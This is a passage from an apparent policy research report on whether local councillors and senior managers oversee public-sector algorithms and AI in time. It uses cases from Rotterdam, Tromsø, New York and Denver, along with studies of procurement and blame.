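The best evidence on leaders since then comes from interviews. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Fenning spoke to 35 people from 22 organisations, including local authorities, central government bodies and private companies. Most of the authorities were relatively advanced, but Fenning still found that senior leaders could be enthusiastic about AI without the practical knowledge to implement it. One interviewee said that some leaders and elected members "don't really understand what it is or what it can do" and were afraid of cyberattacks. Another thought that people felt they had to be doing something with AI but did not know which problem they wanted it to solve.

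Fenning's interviews help explain why so few respondents to the LGA survey complained about a lack of support. One official described plenty of support from above but no working budget. Another, apparently a senior figure, admitted that the authority was relying on people who had "been in this game a bit too long" to decide how to use technology that younger colleagues understood better. That remark is valuable because the speaker seems to be describing their own limits. The other comments on leadership come from officials and outside experts, so they have the same weakness as the Dutch interviews.

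Senior managers who speak in public are often enthusiastic about innovation. In The MJ's article, Alison McKenzie-Folan, a spokesperson for Solace, the organisation of senior local government officers, described "a real hunger for innovation" across local government and an opportunity to save money. A leader with that attitude may well approve projects early, but would not necessarily ask how many residents a risk score wrongly flags.

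In April 2026 the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) held four drop-in sessions on AI ethics and heard from 60 authorities. Participants said they lacked the skills and training to buy, use and govern AI tools, according to MHCLG Digital's *From engagement to delivery* (2026). They found the available guidance confusing and too general for everyday decisions, and wanted to know what minimum standards applied to everyone. They also said authorities usually treated ethics as only a matter of data protection and legal duties.

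This last complaint matters for councillors who depend on officials for their briefings. A report that covers only data protection can show them that the authority handles personal data lawfully, but not how often a tool makes mistakes or whom those mistakes affect. The ministry is now considering training for councillors and is funding the LGA to help produce practical guidance and a standard template for assessing AI tools. These plans suggest that the ministry sees a gap, but it did not test what councillors knew.

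*Report finds uneven AI readiness across councils* (Eichler, 2026) describes research led by Heriot-Watt University on 208 UK authorities. Some were advancing quickly, but many were still in the earliest stages of digital development. Fenning's enthusiastic leaders in advanced authorities may therefore be better informed than most of their colleagues elsewhere.

### Feeling informed and overseeing well

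None of these researchers measured whether leaders oversee algorithmic systems well. Interviews come closest to explaining how involvement works, because people can describe what happened, in what order and why. A survey would have picked up almost nothing of the Dutch fraud case. But twelve interviews are too few to show how common a pattern is, and people who work for a leader see only part of what that leader does.

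Self-ratings let politicians speak for themselves, and Hatz and colleagues had enough respondents to describe a large group. But how informed politicians feel may not match how informed they are. In the invented municipality with 10,000 benefit recipients, a councillor who hears that the model is 90% accurate might feel adequately informed and vote for it. A colleague who knows enough to ask about people born abroad who are wrongly flagged, and gets no answer, might feel inadequately informed but would be the better overseer. For the same reason, good training could lower self-ratings at first, as councillors discover what they should have been asking.

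Surveys of organisations are useful for counting how many have a policy, a training course or a named person in charge, but they are less reliable about people. The head of IT can report that the authority has an AI policy, but may not know whether any councillor has read it. Respondents may also want to present their authority in a good light. In the Local Government Association's similar survey about data, *Local government data capacity and capability*, heads of data or people in equivalent posts answered for 96 organisations, so they too were partly rating their own work.

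A better test would examine particular systems. For each one, researchers could use committee papers, contracts and minutes to find out when councillors and senior managers first heard of it, which figures they received, what they asked and whether anything changed as a result. Local audit offices are well placed to do this. Researchers could also give councillors a realistic report on a risk score that leaves out error rates by group, and see whether they notice.

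Such a test could rank authorities very differently from the surveys. Cherwell's councillors would count as involved on almost any questionnaire, because a committee of them approves the council's benefits scheme every year. A study of the committee's papers would also show that the 2025 covering report contained none of the scheme's own results.

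## What has happened when leaders became involved late?

Failures in Rotterdam, Tromsø in northern Norway and New York City are better documented than the fraud case in Jonk and Iren's interviews. Only Rotterdam closely fits their pattern of leaders stepping in after something has gone wrong. In Tromsø, senior managers started the project but saw the finished documents only four days before the public did, and in New York, the mayor launched the tool.

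### Rotterdam's welfare model

In 2017 Rotterdam began using a machine learning model to help decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consultancy Accenture built it (Feathers, 2023, *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*). The developers trained it on 12,707 past investigations, according to a WIRED story republished by PS News (2023). The model gave each of the city's roughly 30,000 recipients a risk score. It used hundreds of details about each person, ranging from address to mental health history and hobbies (Lighthouse Reports, *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*).

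Officials considered the scores when they chose whom to investigate, so this was ADM with a person still making the decision. A high score could lead to an investigation, but it did not itself end anyone's payments. Feathers therefore overstates the model's role by describing it as a means of denying benefits to tens of thousands of people.

It is unclear when aldermen and senior managers first heard of the model, and they could easily have missed it. The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, examined Rotterdam's use of algorithms in 2021. Its report, *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), describes an organisation where nobody had a complete list of the algorithms, coordinated them centrally or had final responsibility for them. Developers and users also did not consult each other enough.

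In July 2019, Rotterdam councillors debated the use of SyRI, the national fraud detection system, in two neighbourhoods, Bloemhof and Hillesluis. By then the city had been using a similar model of its own for about two years.

The audit office published its report on 15 April 2021, and others reacted within days. Two members of the national parliament put questions to the government on 16 April. On 19 April the trade union federation FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) wrote to the councillors, asking the council to stop profiling residents until it was clear whether this was lawful, and to help welfare recipients with their paperwork instead.

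The executive accepted all six of the audit office's recommendations. Its plan of 26 July (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021) divided responsibility for high-risk algorithms among politicians, policy staff and those who check their work. The city would hire an algorithm expert, give its privacy officer more duties and set up an advisory board. A council committee held a briefing on the audit on 16 September, five months after publication. The city also paused the model at some point in 2021.

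On 6 March 2023 Lighthouse Reports (2023), a non-profit newsroom, and WIRED published their own investigation. They had obtained the model and its training data under freedom of information law, though Feathers reports that officials sent some of the key information by accident. The journalists rebuilt and tested the system. They found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender, according to the text that the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher in AI ethics, told them that its predictions were essentially "random guessing".

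The journalists' findings go well beyond the audit, which had warned only that the model might produce biased results, for example because it used a variable that stood in for low literacy. But the audit had more practical effect, since the city had stopped using the model long before the journalists published.

The council then asked the audit office for a second investigation, *Kleur bekennen*, which Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI* describes as much milder than the first. In October 2024, three and a half years after the first audit, van Heezik was still reporting back to a council committee on an alderman's promise about a policy framework for algorithms (*Afdoening toezegging*, 2024).

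The harm is hard to measure in money. Some of it fell on people like Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two whom the model rated as high risk and the city investigated repeatedly. The city also can't know what it gained from the model, because it had no guidelines for evaluating algorithms and did not check whether they worked better than its older methods.

#### Would earlier involvement have helped?

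Involving councillors earlier would probably have helped, at least with the choice of data. Councillors don't need to know statistics to object when a city treats poor reading skills as a possible sign of fraud or uses someone's hobbies to calculate a risk score. If the executive had shown the council the list of variables in 2017, councillors might have rejected some of them.

Nobody can tell from a list of variables that a model is barely better than chance. Somebody has to compare its results with those of random checks or the old routine, and report the comparison in a form that politicians can use. Rotterdam had staff and consultants who could build a model, so it could probably have found somebody to test one. Leaders needed to ask for that test, even if they couldn't run it themselves.

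The records were also too poor for anyone to check the work afterwards. In an answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government passed on the city's assurance that it critically assessed whether each variable was useful and non-discriminatory, but the audit had shown that the city did not record these checks well enough. An alderman who asked in 2019 whether the model was fair might have received the same assurance and had few records to check it against.

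A lack of law explains little of what happened in Rotterdam. Gemeente Rotterdam's *PIA Rapportage* (2023), a privacy assessment of how the city investigates benefits, notes that European data protection law has applied since May 2018. The city reads that law as requiring a new assessment of existing high-risk uses of personal data every three years. The rule was therefore in force for most of the model's life. From October 2022, the assessment's drafting history includes the algorithm expert the city had planned to hire, so at least one promised change reached the daily work.

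### Tromsø's invented sources

In Tromsø, staff used ChatGPT while writing a report on which schools and nurseries to close, and the report cited research that did not exist. The case involved no risk score or automated decision. Councillors would still have decided on the closures themselves, but based on false evidence.

Most of the dates below come from *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), an external review the municipality commissioned from the consulting and law firm PwC. The last row comes from the local newspaper iTromsø.

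| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 October 2021 | The council adopts principles for future changes to schools, including a preference for fewer and larger ones |
| January 2024 | The chief executive's management group appoints a project group |
| 2 September 2024 | The municipality adopts its first AI policy |
| 14 February 2025 | The chief executive and the education director receive the finished documents |
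| 18 February 2025 | The executive committee, a smaller body of elected politicians, sees the proposal, and public consultation opens |
| 27 March 2025 | The administration learns that sources are wrong or missing |
| 30 June 2025 | PwC delivers its review |
| 30 September 2025 | iTromsø reports that the chief executive is stepping down |

#### How the sources got in

The project group encouraged its members to use AI to reduce the work of writing. Someone had ChatGPT summarise an existing text on school sizes and then asked it for sources. ChatGPT supplied correctly formatted references with plausible Norwegian names, titles and publishers. PwC lists seven invented references, all in a chapter on research.

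People inside the project had doubts. The notes of the group's 22nd meeting include a reminder to use AI responsibly, and someone left a comment in the working draft asking whether AI had generated the sources. According to a headline in iTromsø, there was a warning about errors in the sources two months before the report came out. The people who led the writing told PwC they had started checking the reference list but never finished.

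No single person was responsible for that check. Each author checked their own text, and the rest of the project group read as much as they chose to. The group had listed 21 risks at the start. It rated resistance from local communities and a lack of political support among the highest, but the list did not include the use of AI or poor quality control, and nobody updated it.

The deadline made matters worse. The group lost two days when somebody decided that the report should go to the executive committee on 18 February. The chief executive and the education director received it on a Friday, and staff presented it to the heads of schools and other units the following Monday. Managers told PwC that this was too little time to read it.

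#### How the errors came out

Staff at the University of Tromsø looked up the report's sources while preparing the teacher training programme's response to the consultation. They could not find several of the sources and told the media. Journalists then contacted the municipality. According to *Skolen min*, iTromsø's account of its own investigation (Giske, Skog and colleagues, 2026), the newspaper searched library catalogues and rang researchers cited in the report, who said that the references and quotations did not exist.

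The municipality admitted the errors, stopped the consultation and withdrew the proposal. Tromsø kommune's *Møteinnkalling* (2025) lists a briefing on the case on the executive committee's agenda for 8 April. The education director, Kari Henriksen, resigned. Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø* quotes Henriksen's statement that a leader has to take responsibility for errors in their area.

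The chief executive, Stig Tore Johnsen, left later that year. Giske and colleagues count this among the results of the AI affair, but it had at least one other cause. While looking into the school report, iTromsø discovered that the municipality had broken procurement rules when it hired a school expert for the project. The newspaper later identified nearly 300 possibly unlawful contracts, worth more than 200 million kroner. SKUP (2026), a Norwegian foundation for investigative journalism, attributes Johnsen's departure to investigations of procurement and other failings in the administration.

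#### Did AI affect the proposal?

PwC concluded that the invented sources made no difference to the proposal. The sources appeared in a passage on the link between school size and quality, and the council had already decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer, larger schools.

This is convincing about the general direction, but less so about which schools should close, since the 2021 principles did not name any. PwC could not work out what had been decisive for the proposed structure, or how the project had weighed the council's principles against each other. Because nobody can reconstruct how people made the choice, it is hard to be sure that AI had no influence on it.

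The municipality refused to release the chat logs, and the newspaper iTromsø and other media appealed. The county governor, who represents the national government, eventually decided that chat logs fall under Norway's freedom of information law. iTromsø received several hundred pages. In September 2025 it reported that somebody had asked ChatGPT which schools could be closed, and that the project leader had told ChatGPT not to check text and sources.

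Giske and colleagues write in one place that the municipality used ChatGPT to generate the whole school report, and in another that AI generated part of it. The second claim is safer. They wrote their account as an entry for a journalism prize, so they had a reason to make the discovery sound as large as possible. PwC worked for the municipality, examined the organisation rather than individuals, and did not independently verify what people told it. According to iTromsø, PwC did have the logs, so the two sides disagree at least partly about how to interpret the same material.

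#### Were the leaders late?

Formally, Tromsø's leaders were involved from the beginning. More than two years before the project started, the council had set a framework that required systematic analysis of any changes against the agreed principles. The framework also included guideline limits of 600 pupils for primary schools and 900 for lower secondary schools. The chief executive's management group started the project and served as its steering group. In November 2024, Johnsen invited the editors of local newspapers to a meeting at the town hall, which iTromsø (2025) describes as the start of its own work on school closures.

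The management group never gave the project a proper mandate and received no regular reports on it. The people writing the report attended the group's meetings only towards the end. Some employees felt that the project was controlled from the top, while those writing the report wanted their leaders to be more involved. The leaders told PwC that they weren't supposed to manage the details.

A chief executive shouldn't spend time checking footnotes, and reading the report earlier would probably not have been enough to catch the invented sources. One of the two heads of the schools section received a draft two weeks before publication because of holidays, and the sources still got through. PwC thought that managers' reviews were too general to catch errors of this kind. Leaders would have done better to ask, some months earlier, who was going to check the evidence.

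The education department already had a procedure that might have prompted that question, but some of the people writing the school report had never heard of it. Under the procedure, managers were supposed to follow the writing closely and review the text before it went to politicians.

The municipality also had a September 2024 AI policy that told staff never to assume AI text was correct and always to check it. It announced the policy on its intranet but provided no training, and PwC could not establish whether the policy was already in force when the group used ChatGPT. Senior people had some idea of the risk. The municipality had considered buying a paid version of Microsoft's Copilot for everyone and decided that the organisation was not mature enough. It still paid for some employees' individual accounts with services such as ChatGPT if their manager approved. On the school project,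 staff mostly used private accounts.

The project was also under financial pressure, because Tromsø had to cut several hundred million kroner to avoid state control of its finances. The project lost its first school adviser in September 2024, other members were on sick leave for long periods, and there was a hiring freeze. The people who led the writing asked for more expertise but did not get it. But checking seven references takes an afternoon, so the lack of money explains the pressure on the project better than it explains the failure to check them.

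The failed project took more than a year of work and delayed a decision that was meant to save money from 2026. In August 2026 the state placed Tromsø under strict financial control, with a state official approving its budget and loans, as Hansen and Wingstad (2026) report in *Nå er Tromsø på Robek*. The municipality's finances were poor long before anyone used ChatGPT on the project, so the project's failure can have been only a small part of the reason.

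Councillors can receive bad evidence even when nobody has used AI. iTromsø also reported about 100 arithmetical errors in Tromsø's school documents, and several pages of old research copied into the report. According to *Beklager feil i skolerapporter* (Holmquist, 2026), the consultancy KS Konsulent admitted in December 2026 that text from earlier reports had remained in its analyses of other municipalities' schools. The company stood by its recommendations and promised better quality control. ChatGPT made it quicker to produce convincing references, but a council that asks only whether staff used AI would miss many errors of this kind.

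The public consultation worked well as a check. The proposal had not yet gone to the full council for a decision, so no school closed because of it. If the municipality had gone straight to a vote, the people most likely to notice the errors would have read the report only after the vote.

### New York's business chatbot

In New York, the city's leadership initiated the project. Mayor Eric Adams launched a chatbot in October 2023 on MyCity, the city's online portal, to answer business owners' questions. It used Microsoft's AI services. The chatbot only gave information, and the owners decided what to do with it.

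In March 2024 The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot was telling people to break the law. According to the chatbot, landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips and shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in New York, and the city council itself had passed the ban on cashless shops.

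Adams acknowledged that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online as a pilot while the city worked on it, and it was still online when he left office. In January 2026, when the city was looking for savings, his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down. He called it unusable and put its cost at around half a million dollars.

A test before the launch might have prevented this. Earlier involvement by the mayor could not have, because he was there from the start. The city employs lawyers and inspectors who know the rules for landlords, restaurants and shops, and they could have asked the chatbot a few hundred common questions and checked its answers. The journalists did something similar from outside. Neither money nor law seems to have been the main obstacle. Somebody with authority had to decide how many wrong answers were acceptable and delay the launch until the chatbot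 met that standard.

In 2024, Adams knew about the errors within days of the report, but the chatbot stayed up for almost two more years. Knowing about a problem led to a quick halt in Tromsø, whereas New York had no agreed point at which the mayor had to withdraw the tool.

### Systems that governments cancelled

Three well-known failures are too few to show what usually makes a government drop a system. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand, Sander and Warne (2022) identified 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. These included systems for fraud detection, child protection and policing.

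Governments usually had more than one reason for stopping the use of a system. Some doubted that it worked. Others faced criticism from civil society groups, press investigations, legal challenges or intervention by politicians. These pressures often reinforce each other. In Rotterdam, for instance, an audit led to questions in parliament and a letter from campaigners within four days, so it would be misleading to attribute the pause to only one of them.

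The study's count of 61 cancelled systems doesn't show how often systems fail. Researchers can find a cancelled system only if it left a public trace, and a court case or newspaper investigation leaves a much bigger trace than a manager quietly ending a disappointing pilot. The study therefore probably undercounts cancellations that began with internal review. It also has no comparison group of systems that governments kept, so it can't establish whether early political involvement makes a cancellation less likely.

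A cancellation can be the result of good oversight. If a council tests a risk score for three months, sees that it doesn't work and stops, its leaders have done their job. The supplier prompted Gedling's cancellation, so that case provides little evidence about oversight either way.

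## What keeps councillors and senior managers from being involved earlier?

The fullest explanation of councils' late involvement comes from the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch organisation that studies the social effects of technology. The national associations of municipalities, councillors and council clerks (the officials who support the council rather than the executive) asked it how councils could have better debates about digital technology. *Raad weten met digitalisering* (Das, Faasse and colleagues, 2020) draws first on earlier research, keyword searches of council debate records, and conversations with experts, clerks and support staff, and then on interviews and focus groups with councillors and aldermen. It lists 28 people: ten councillors, five aldermen, eight clerks and support staff, and five outside experts.

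Unlike Jonk and Iren's interviews, the study includes politicians talking about their own work. Most of these politicians came from larger cities, and people who join a focus group on digital technology are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so the average councillor may well be less involved than those in the study.

Das and colleagues found that councils rarely debated digital technology or its effects on residents. Even where the municipality made heavy use of data and algorithms, the council set almost no limits. Several people said that the council mainly reacted. Councillors often asked questions because the media had reported an abuse or a risk. Their questions were usually about privacy, and they asked what the municipality was allowed to do without discussing what they wanted it to do. Most were soon satisfied when the executive promised to comply with data protection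 law and anonymise the data as far as possible.

The study covers much more than ADM, including delivery apps, holiday rentals and smart lampposts. Das and colleagues also don't report how many debates they found, so the study can't show how often councils discussed risk scores.

### The smart doorbell

One municipality was trying out smart doorbells, which have a built-in camera, but its council had never discussed them. At an information evening there, one councillor said that the doorbell didn't interest him and that he couldn't have an opinion about everything. He preferred to spend his time on problems such as neighbourhoods where people felt unsafe. A committee member agreed, and doubted that the council should discuss such things at all, because there were far too many digital applications to deal with.

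Later that evening the councillor changed his mind. He had just heard that most of these doorbells also film the public road, including neighbours and passers-by, and that the recordings go to Amazon's servers in the United States. Now he wanted the council to debate it.

He only needed to hear what the doorbell recorded and where the recordings went, not how it worked. But a doorbell is an easy case, because everybody knows what a camera does. With a benefits risk score, somebody would have to work out whom it wrongly flags before there was anything comparable to tell him. The committee member also had a point, because a council can't debate every application and somebody has to pick out the few that matter.

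### Three causes

Das and colleagues give three reasons why councils paid so little attention:

- Councillors were often unaware of the effects that digital technology can have on residents. They saw it as a way to make services more efficient, and so they didn't notice that there was a political choice to make.
- Many thought they lacked the technical knowledge, and were unsure what powers they had. According to one clerk, councillors said outright that the subject was too specialised for them.
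- Councillors and aldermen both tended to see digital technology as implementation, which is the executive's job. Aldermen valued the council's involvement but didn't want councillors to do the alderman's work, especially where a process already existed.

An evening like the one about doorbells can do a lot to raise awareness. Das and colleagues consider the worry about technical knowledge a misunderstanding, because councillors have to judge a tool's effects on residents rather than its code. But they can only do that if somebody tells them what the effects are. In the focus groups, councillors tried a five-step method for thinking through a digital project and still found it hard to map all the effects alone.

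The belief that data-driven and automated decisions are a matter of implementation is probably the hardest of the three to change, because it suits both councillors, who get a shorter agenda, and aldermen, who get more freedom to act.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. Five years after a councillor and an alderman from Utrecht took part in the Rathenau study, auditors found that the city's council still received only outline information about algorithms. According to Gemeente Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025), a summary of the audit, the city had a policy for using algorithms responsibly, but staff did not apply the internal guidelines consistently and mostly failed to follow up risks.

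### How councils work

Even councillors who know what is at stake have little time. Most Dutch councillors do the job part-time. *Om de controle door de raad* (Peters and Castenmiller, 2019), a study for the Dutch interior ministry of how ten councils used their powers, found that councillors often felt overloaded. Municipalities had taken on more tasks, and the growing number of parties on many councils had added to the workload.

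Councillors' late involvement is partly their own choice. Some members of the executive wanted more opportunity to involve the council while a policy was still open, but councils decide their own agendas, and councillors preferred to meet only about concrete proposals. By the time a risk score has become a concrete proposal, somebody has usually chosen its purpose and its data.

Councils and their organisations also divide the work by subject. One councillor told Das and colleagues that any digital question went straight to the sector concerned, such as mobility, social services or safety. Similar tools can have similar effects across these sectors, but nobody compares them.

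In March 2026, the city of Berkeley, California, was considering three separate items on police surveillance, covering community video streams, fixed cameras and drones. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board, which oversees the police, warned the council in its letter *Flock Safety* (2026) that all three involved the same supplier, which already provided the police with licence-plate readers. Together, the three items would make one company the supplier of all the department's active surveillance equipment. A councillor who read the proposals separately could easily have missed this.

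Municipalities no longer make some decisions on their own. Dutch municipalities have been responsible for youth care since 2015, and usually buy it through a joint regional body. Some municipalities have experimented with data that might show early which families will need help. If a regional body adopted a model based on such data, no single council could set limits on it. According to Das and colleagues, many councillors feel distant from decisions about youth care and are unsure how to influence them.

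Peters and Castenmiller describe the same problem for regional cooperation in general. It was still a concern when *Verlengd bestuur, verminderde grip?* (Hommels, 2026), a study for the councillors' association, examined democratic control of regional bodies. One of the organisations in Jonk and Iren's study worked for seven municipalities, so seven councils shared responsibility for overseeing the same staff.

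Councillors also depend on the executive for most of their information. In the ten councils that Peters and Castenmiller studied, the executive drafted almost all the frameworks that the council was supposed to set, and councillors made occasional changes. Peters and Castenmiller don't object to this in itself, and argue in *Kaderstelling en controle in de praktijk*, a summary on Gemeente.nu, that a council can still do its job if the executive makes the options and their consequences clear.

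In *Decentrale taak is politieke zaak* (2020), the Raad voor het Openbaar Bestuur (ROB) examined how nine municipalities made policy on care and welfare. Executives nearly always presented the council with a single option, which some councils preferred. Councillors were often unsure how much freedom they had, and a single option gave them no way to find out. If the executive in the invented municipality presented only one option, the council would never hear of the fairer alternative model.

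The council's own papers can be another obstacle. *Verbetering kwaliteit Nederlandse Raads- en stateninformatievoorziening* (Ritsema and s’Jacob, 2025), a presentation on the information systems of Dutch municipal and provincial councils, lists unreadable documents, poor search functions and outdated technology among the problems, along with suppliers who don't listen and are hard to leave. Councils thus have some of the same problems with their own software as the departments they oversee.

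Finally, routine scrutiny gives councillors and managers few occasions to ask whether a tool works. Peters and Castenmiller distinguish between gathering information and judging it against a standard. Councillors gathered plenty of information but rarely judged it, or did so only implicitly, and many felt that they had done their job once they had asked for it. The exception was money, because the council has to approve the accounts every year, while most risk scores have no fixed date for review. The annual approval may help to explain why the leaders in Jonk and Iren's study still focused on money when they held the organisation to account.

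The standard may be missing too. The ROB compared six municipal policy frameworks and found that they mostly lacked a clear vision and did not always distinguish goals from activities.

Apart from the Rathenau study, this Dutch research is about council work in general, not how councils deal with algorithms, and much of it dates from 2019 and 2020. But a council that struggles to steer youth care, which residents often raise with councillors, is unlikely to do better with the software used in it.

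### Purchases that nobody votes on

Much AI is adopted without anyone having to sign a purchase contract, so a council or city manager can't use the signing as a chance to step in earlier.

Johnson and colleagues, in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. In a full purchase, the city publishes what it needs, companies send in proposals, staff score them, and the city negotiates a contract with the winner. Some of the cities also required the council to approve every contract. But the employees described many ways for AI to arrive without going through all this:

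- Staff can buy cheap tools with a government payment card, at their own discretion, if the price is below a threshold. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5.
- Some tools are free, so there is nothing to buy.
- Companies, foundations and universities donate tools. The data company Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology as a gift.
- A city can "piggyback" on another government's contract, often without negotiating its own terms.

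Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities by routes like these. They base this on interviews rather than a count of purchases, and their seven cities were mostly medium-sized or large, so the true share is uncertain.

Price thresholds spare councils from voting on every subscription, which would leave them little time for other work, but the price of software is a poor guide to the harm it can do. One purchasing director explained that the thresholds are meant to direct attention to the riskiest projects, with price as the measure of risk. However, one IT leader recalled an employee who used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the supplier.

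Suppliers can also go straight to the department that would use the tool. In one city, departments such as the police were autonomous enough to buy technology without consulting IT, and the IT leader often found out about cheap purchases only afterwards.

The department may then learn about the product mainly from the people selling it. According to Johnson and colleagues, sales demonstrations strongly influenced what staff believed about a tool, and suppliers often left out basic information unless somebody asked. One team arranged for a chatbot service without discussing with the supplier whether it might give wrong answers, as New York's MyCity chatbot did.

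Even a careful purchase offers little protection if the supplier adds AI later, because the contract is already in place and nobody has to make a new decision. Several cities struggled to switch off AI features in software they couldn't do without. They had more choice with less essential software, and one city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

English authorities have had similar experiences. In joint evidence to a parliamentary committee in early 2025, the Local Government Association and four other bodies described two years of heavy marketing by companies selling AI, often through existing contracts and relationships. The use of existing contracts and relationships also helps to explain how some Dutch municipalities could have ADM without knowing it.

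### Denver's licence-plate cameras

Denver's council knew about the cameras that read licence plates and opposed them, but still had no vote. The cameras came from Flock Safety, the supplier in the Berkeley case. They help the police find vehicles wanted in connection with crimes, but officers decide what to do about a match.

The city installed 111 of these cameras at 70 intersections in 2024 for an eight-month pilot. Mayor Mike Johnston's office then proposed a two-year extension, but after a backlash from residents it asked the council to reject the proposal, according to Government Technology. Axios' *Public outrage grows against Johnston over Flock contract renewal* (2025) reports that the council did so unanimously in May 2025.

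That summer, Johnston's office approved a new contract for just under $500,000, the amount at which the council must approve a contract. In October it extended the arrangement again, this time at no cost. Council member Flor Alvidrez attended a committee meeting about it and said, "This is my only chance to have a voice" (Denver7's *Some Denver council members voice frustration with Flock contract extension*).

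Denver removed Flock's cameras on 31 March 2026. The same day, the council voted 7 to 6 to approve a one-year contract for 50 cameras from another company, Axon (Denver Gazette, *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon*, 2026). Members disagreed about whether to approve it before a task force had worked out safeguards. The contract was worth only $150,000, so even a low-priced contract can evidently go to a council vote.

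None of Rathenau's three causes explains what happened in Denver, where the councillors were aware of the effects, felt competent to judge them and regarded the matter as political. A pilot, a price just below the threshold and a free extension kept the cameras running for months after the council rejected them.

### Savings, blame and votes

Leaders may also have reasons not to look too closely, and one is money. The core spending power of English authorities fell by 22.2% in real terms between 2010/11 and 2024/25, according to evidence from the Local Government Association, which expected authorities to be £6.2 billion short over the next two years. A manager who has to balance this year's budget will be reluctant to delay a tool that is expected to save money, even if debating it first might prevent trouble later.

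Authorities are under pressure to make savings, but it is less certain that AI will produce them. According to the same evidence, several authorities thought it was too early to put a figure on the benefits of AI. A growing number were questioning whether generative AI gave value for money, because the benefits had not appeared as expected.

Fear of blame could also keep politicians away. A councillor who helped set a risk score's limits shares responsibility if it goes wrong, and so is less free to demand answers than one who had never heard of it. Leaders also have less reason to prevent a failure if the public will blame the software or the company that made it.

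Researchers have tested parts of this idea with experiments in which people judge a described case:

| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* | 2,483 people in the Netherlands | They held a public body just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. They held it more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if an outside party had. |
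| Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information on citizens’ blame* | 1,098 people in China | They blamed the government less for errors when AI had made the decision or helped to make it. |
| Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* | Three representative samples in the United States | The researchers tested the worry that the public punishes judges who depart from an algorithm's advice, and found no support for the effects they expected. |

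The studies differ in country, in the type of mistake and in who made the decision, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The experiment by Alon-Barkat and colleagues is the most relevant to a Dutch alderman. It suggests that using an algorithm is unlikely to shield an alderman from blame, although buying one rather than building it may help. This advantage would encourage municipalities to rely on suppliers, over whom councils have the least control.

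None of the three experiments was about councillors, and people may react differently to a short description than to a real scandal. In Tromsø, the education director resigned even though an outside company's chatbot had invented the sources.

Councillors also gain little electorally from preventing harm. If Rotterdam's councillors had removed poor reading skills as a factor in the welfare model in 2017, some residents would have avoided an investigation without knowing it. The councillor at the doorbell evening could reasonably expect more thanks for making a neighbourhood safer.

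This argument rests on how politics generally works, since there seems to be no direct study of how voters treat councillors who oversee algorithms well. Denver residents packed a town hall in October 2025 to protest against the cameras, which suggests that voters can care a great deal when they can see the technology. A benefits score is much harder to see, and claimants who have to send in extra bank statements may never learn that a model selected them.

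### What a council can change by itself

Removing several of these obstacles would take little more than a decision by the council. Das and colleagues suggest that councils ask the executive to include a paragraph on digital technology in its proposals, setting out the likely effects and the available choices. A council can also organise information evenings and ask for two options instead of one.

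They also suggest making one alderman responsible for digital technology. Councillors would then know whom to ask, although the other aldermen might pay less attention to the software in their own departments.

Free tools and software updates come without a proposal, so a paragraph in a proposal can't cover them. Senior managers can do more about these. One city in Johnson and colleagues' study sends everything that involves an outside company, including donations, through a central review. Three cities had set up a separate review for AI, but such a review needs authority. In one city, an IT director turned down a supplier who refused to share basic performance figures. In others, the reviewers had no say in the final decision, and purchases went ahead even though the supplier didn't meet the city's standards.

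Councils could also spend more on their own support. Peters and Castenmiller found that some gave their political parties hardly any money for research and advice, or none at all, which is against the law. Councillors often argued that a council shouldn't spend too much on itself. A few days of a statistician's time would cost little compared with most software contracts, and might be enough to find out which people a model wrongly flags.

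### What needs outside help

Small municipalities find it harder to afford regular independent checks. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), lists funding for these checks among the conditions for democratic control of algorithms, along with enough government staff to do the work and enough knowledge among elected representatives.

Sharing expertise would make the money go further. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, counted 670 algorithms in the national register, 454 of them belonging to municipalities. It also reports a warning from the municipalities' association, VNG, that municipalities are developing AI in parallel and sharing little knowledge. In England, authorities often have to check suppliers themselves, so many ask the same company the same questions. The Local Government Association wants central bodies to do more of this checking, and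 authorities to buy AI jointly.

Joint buying could also give authorities more power over suppliers, which is what they lack most. Companies told several of the American cities that information about their models was confidential, and refused to provide details such as accuracy figures for different demographic groups. Without those figures, nobody in the invented municipality would notice that some groups are wrongly flagged more often than others. A city can refuse these terms more easily when it is buying a new product than when it already depends on the software.

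*Time to reform the procurement of AI in local government*, by Machirori, a researcher at the British research organisation the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues for a national taskforce because local authorities lack the power to change the purchasing frameworks on their own. The taskforce would study the problems with dominant suppliers, coordinate training and arrange independent advice for authorities with few resources. The Local Government Association goes further on one point and suggests making independent verification of AI products compulsory.

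The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems. VNG (2025) judged that Dutch municipalities were not yet equipped to carry out the Act, and called for joint training and an inventory of the systems in use. The high-risk duties were then due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, July 2026). Municipalities have more time to prepare, but their councils will wait longer for whatever information the law obliges suppliers to provide.

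## What do councillors and senior managers need to understand?

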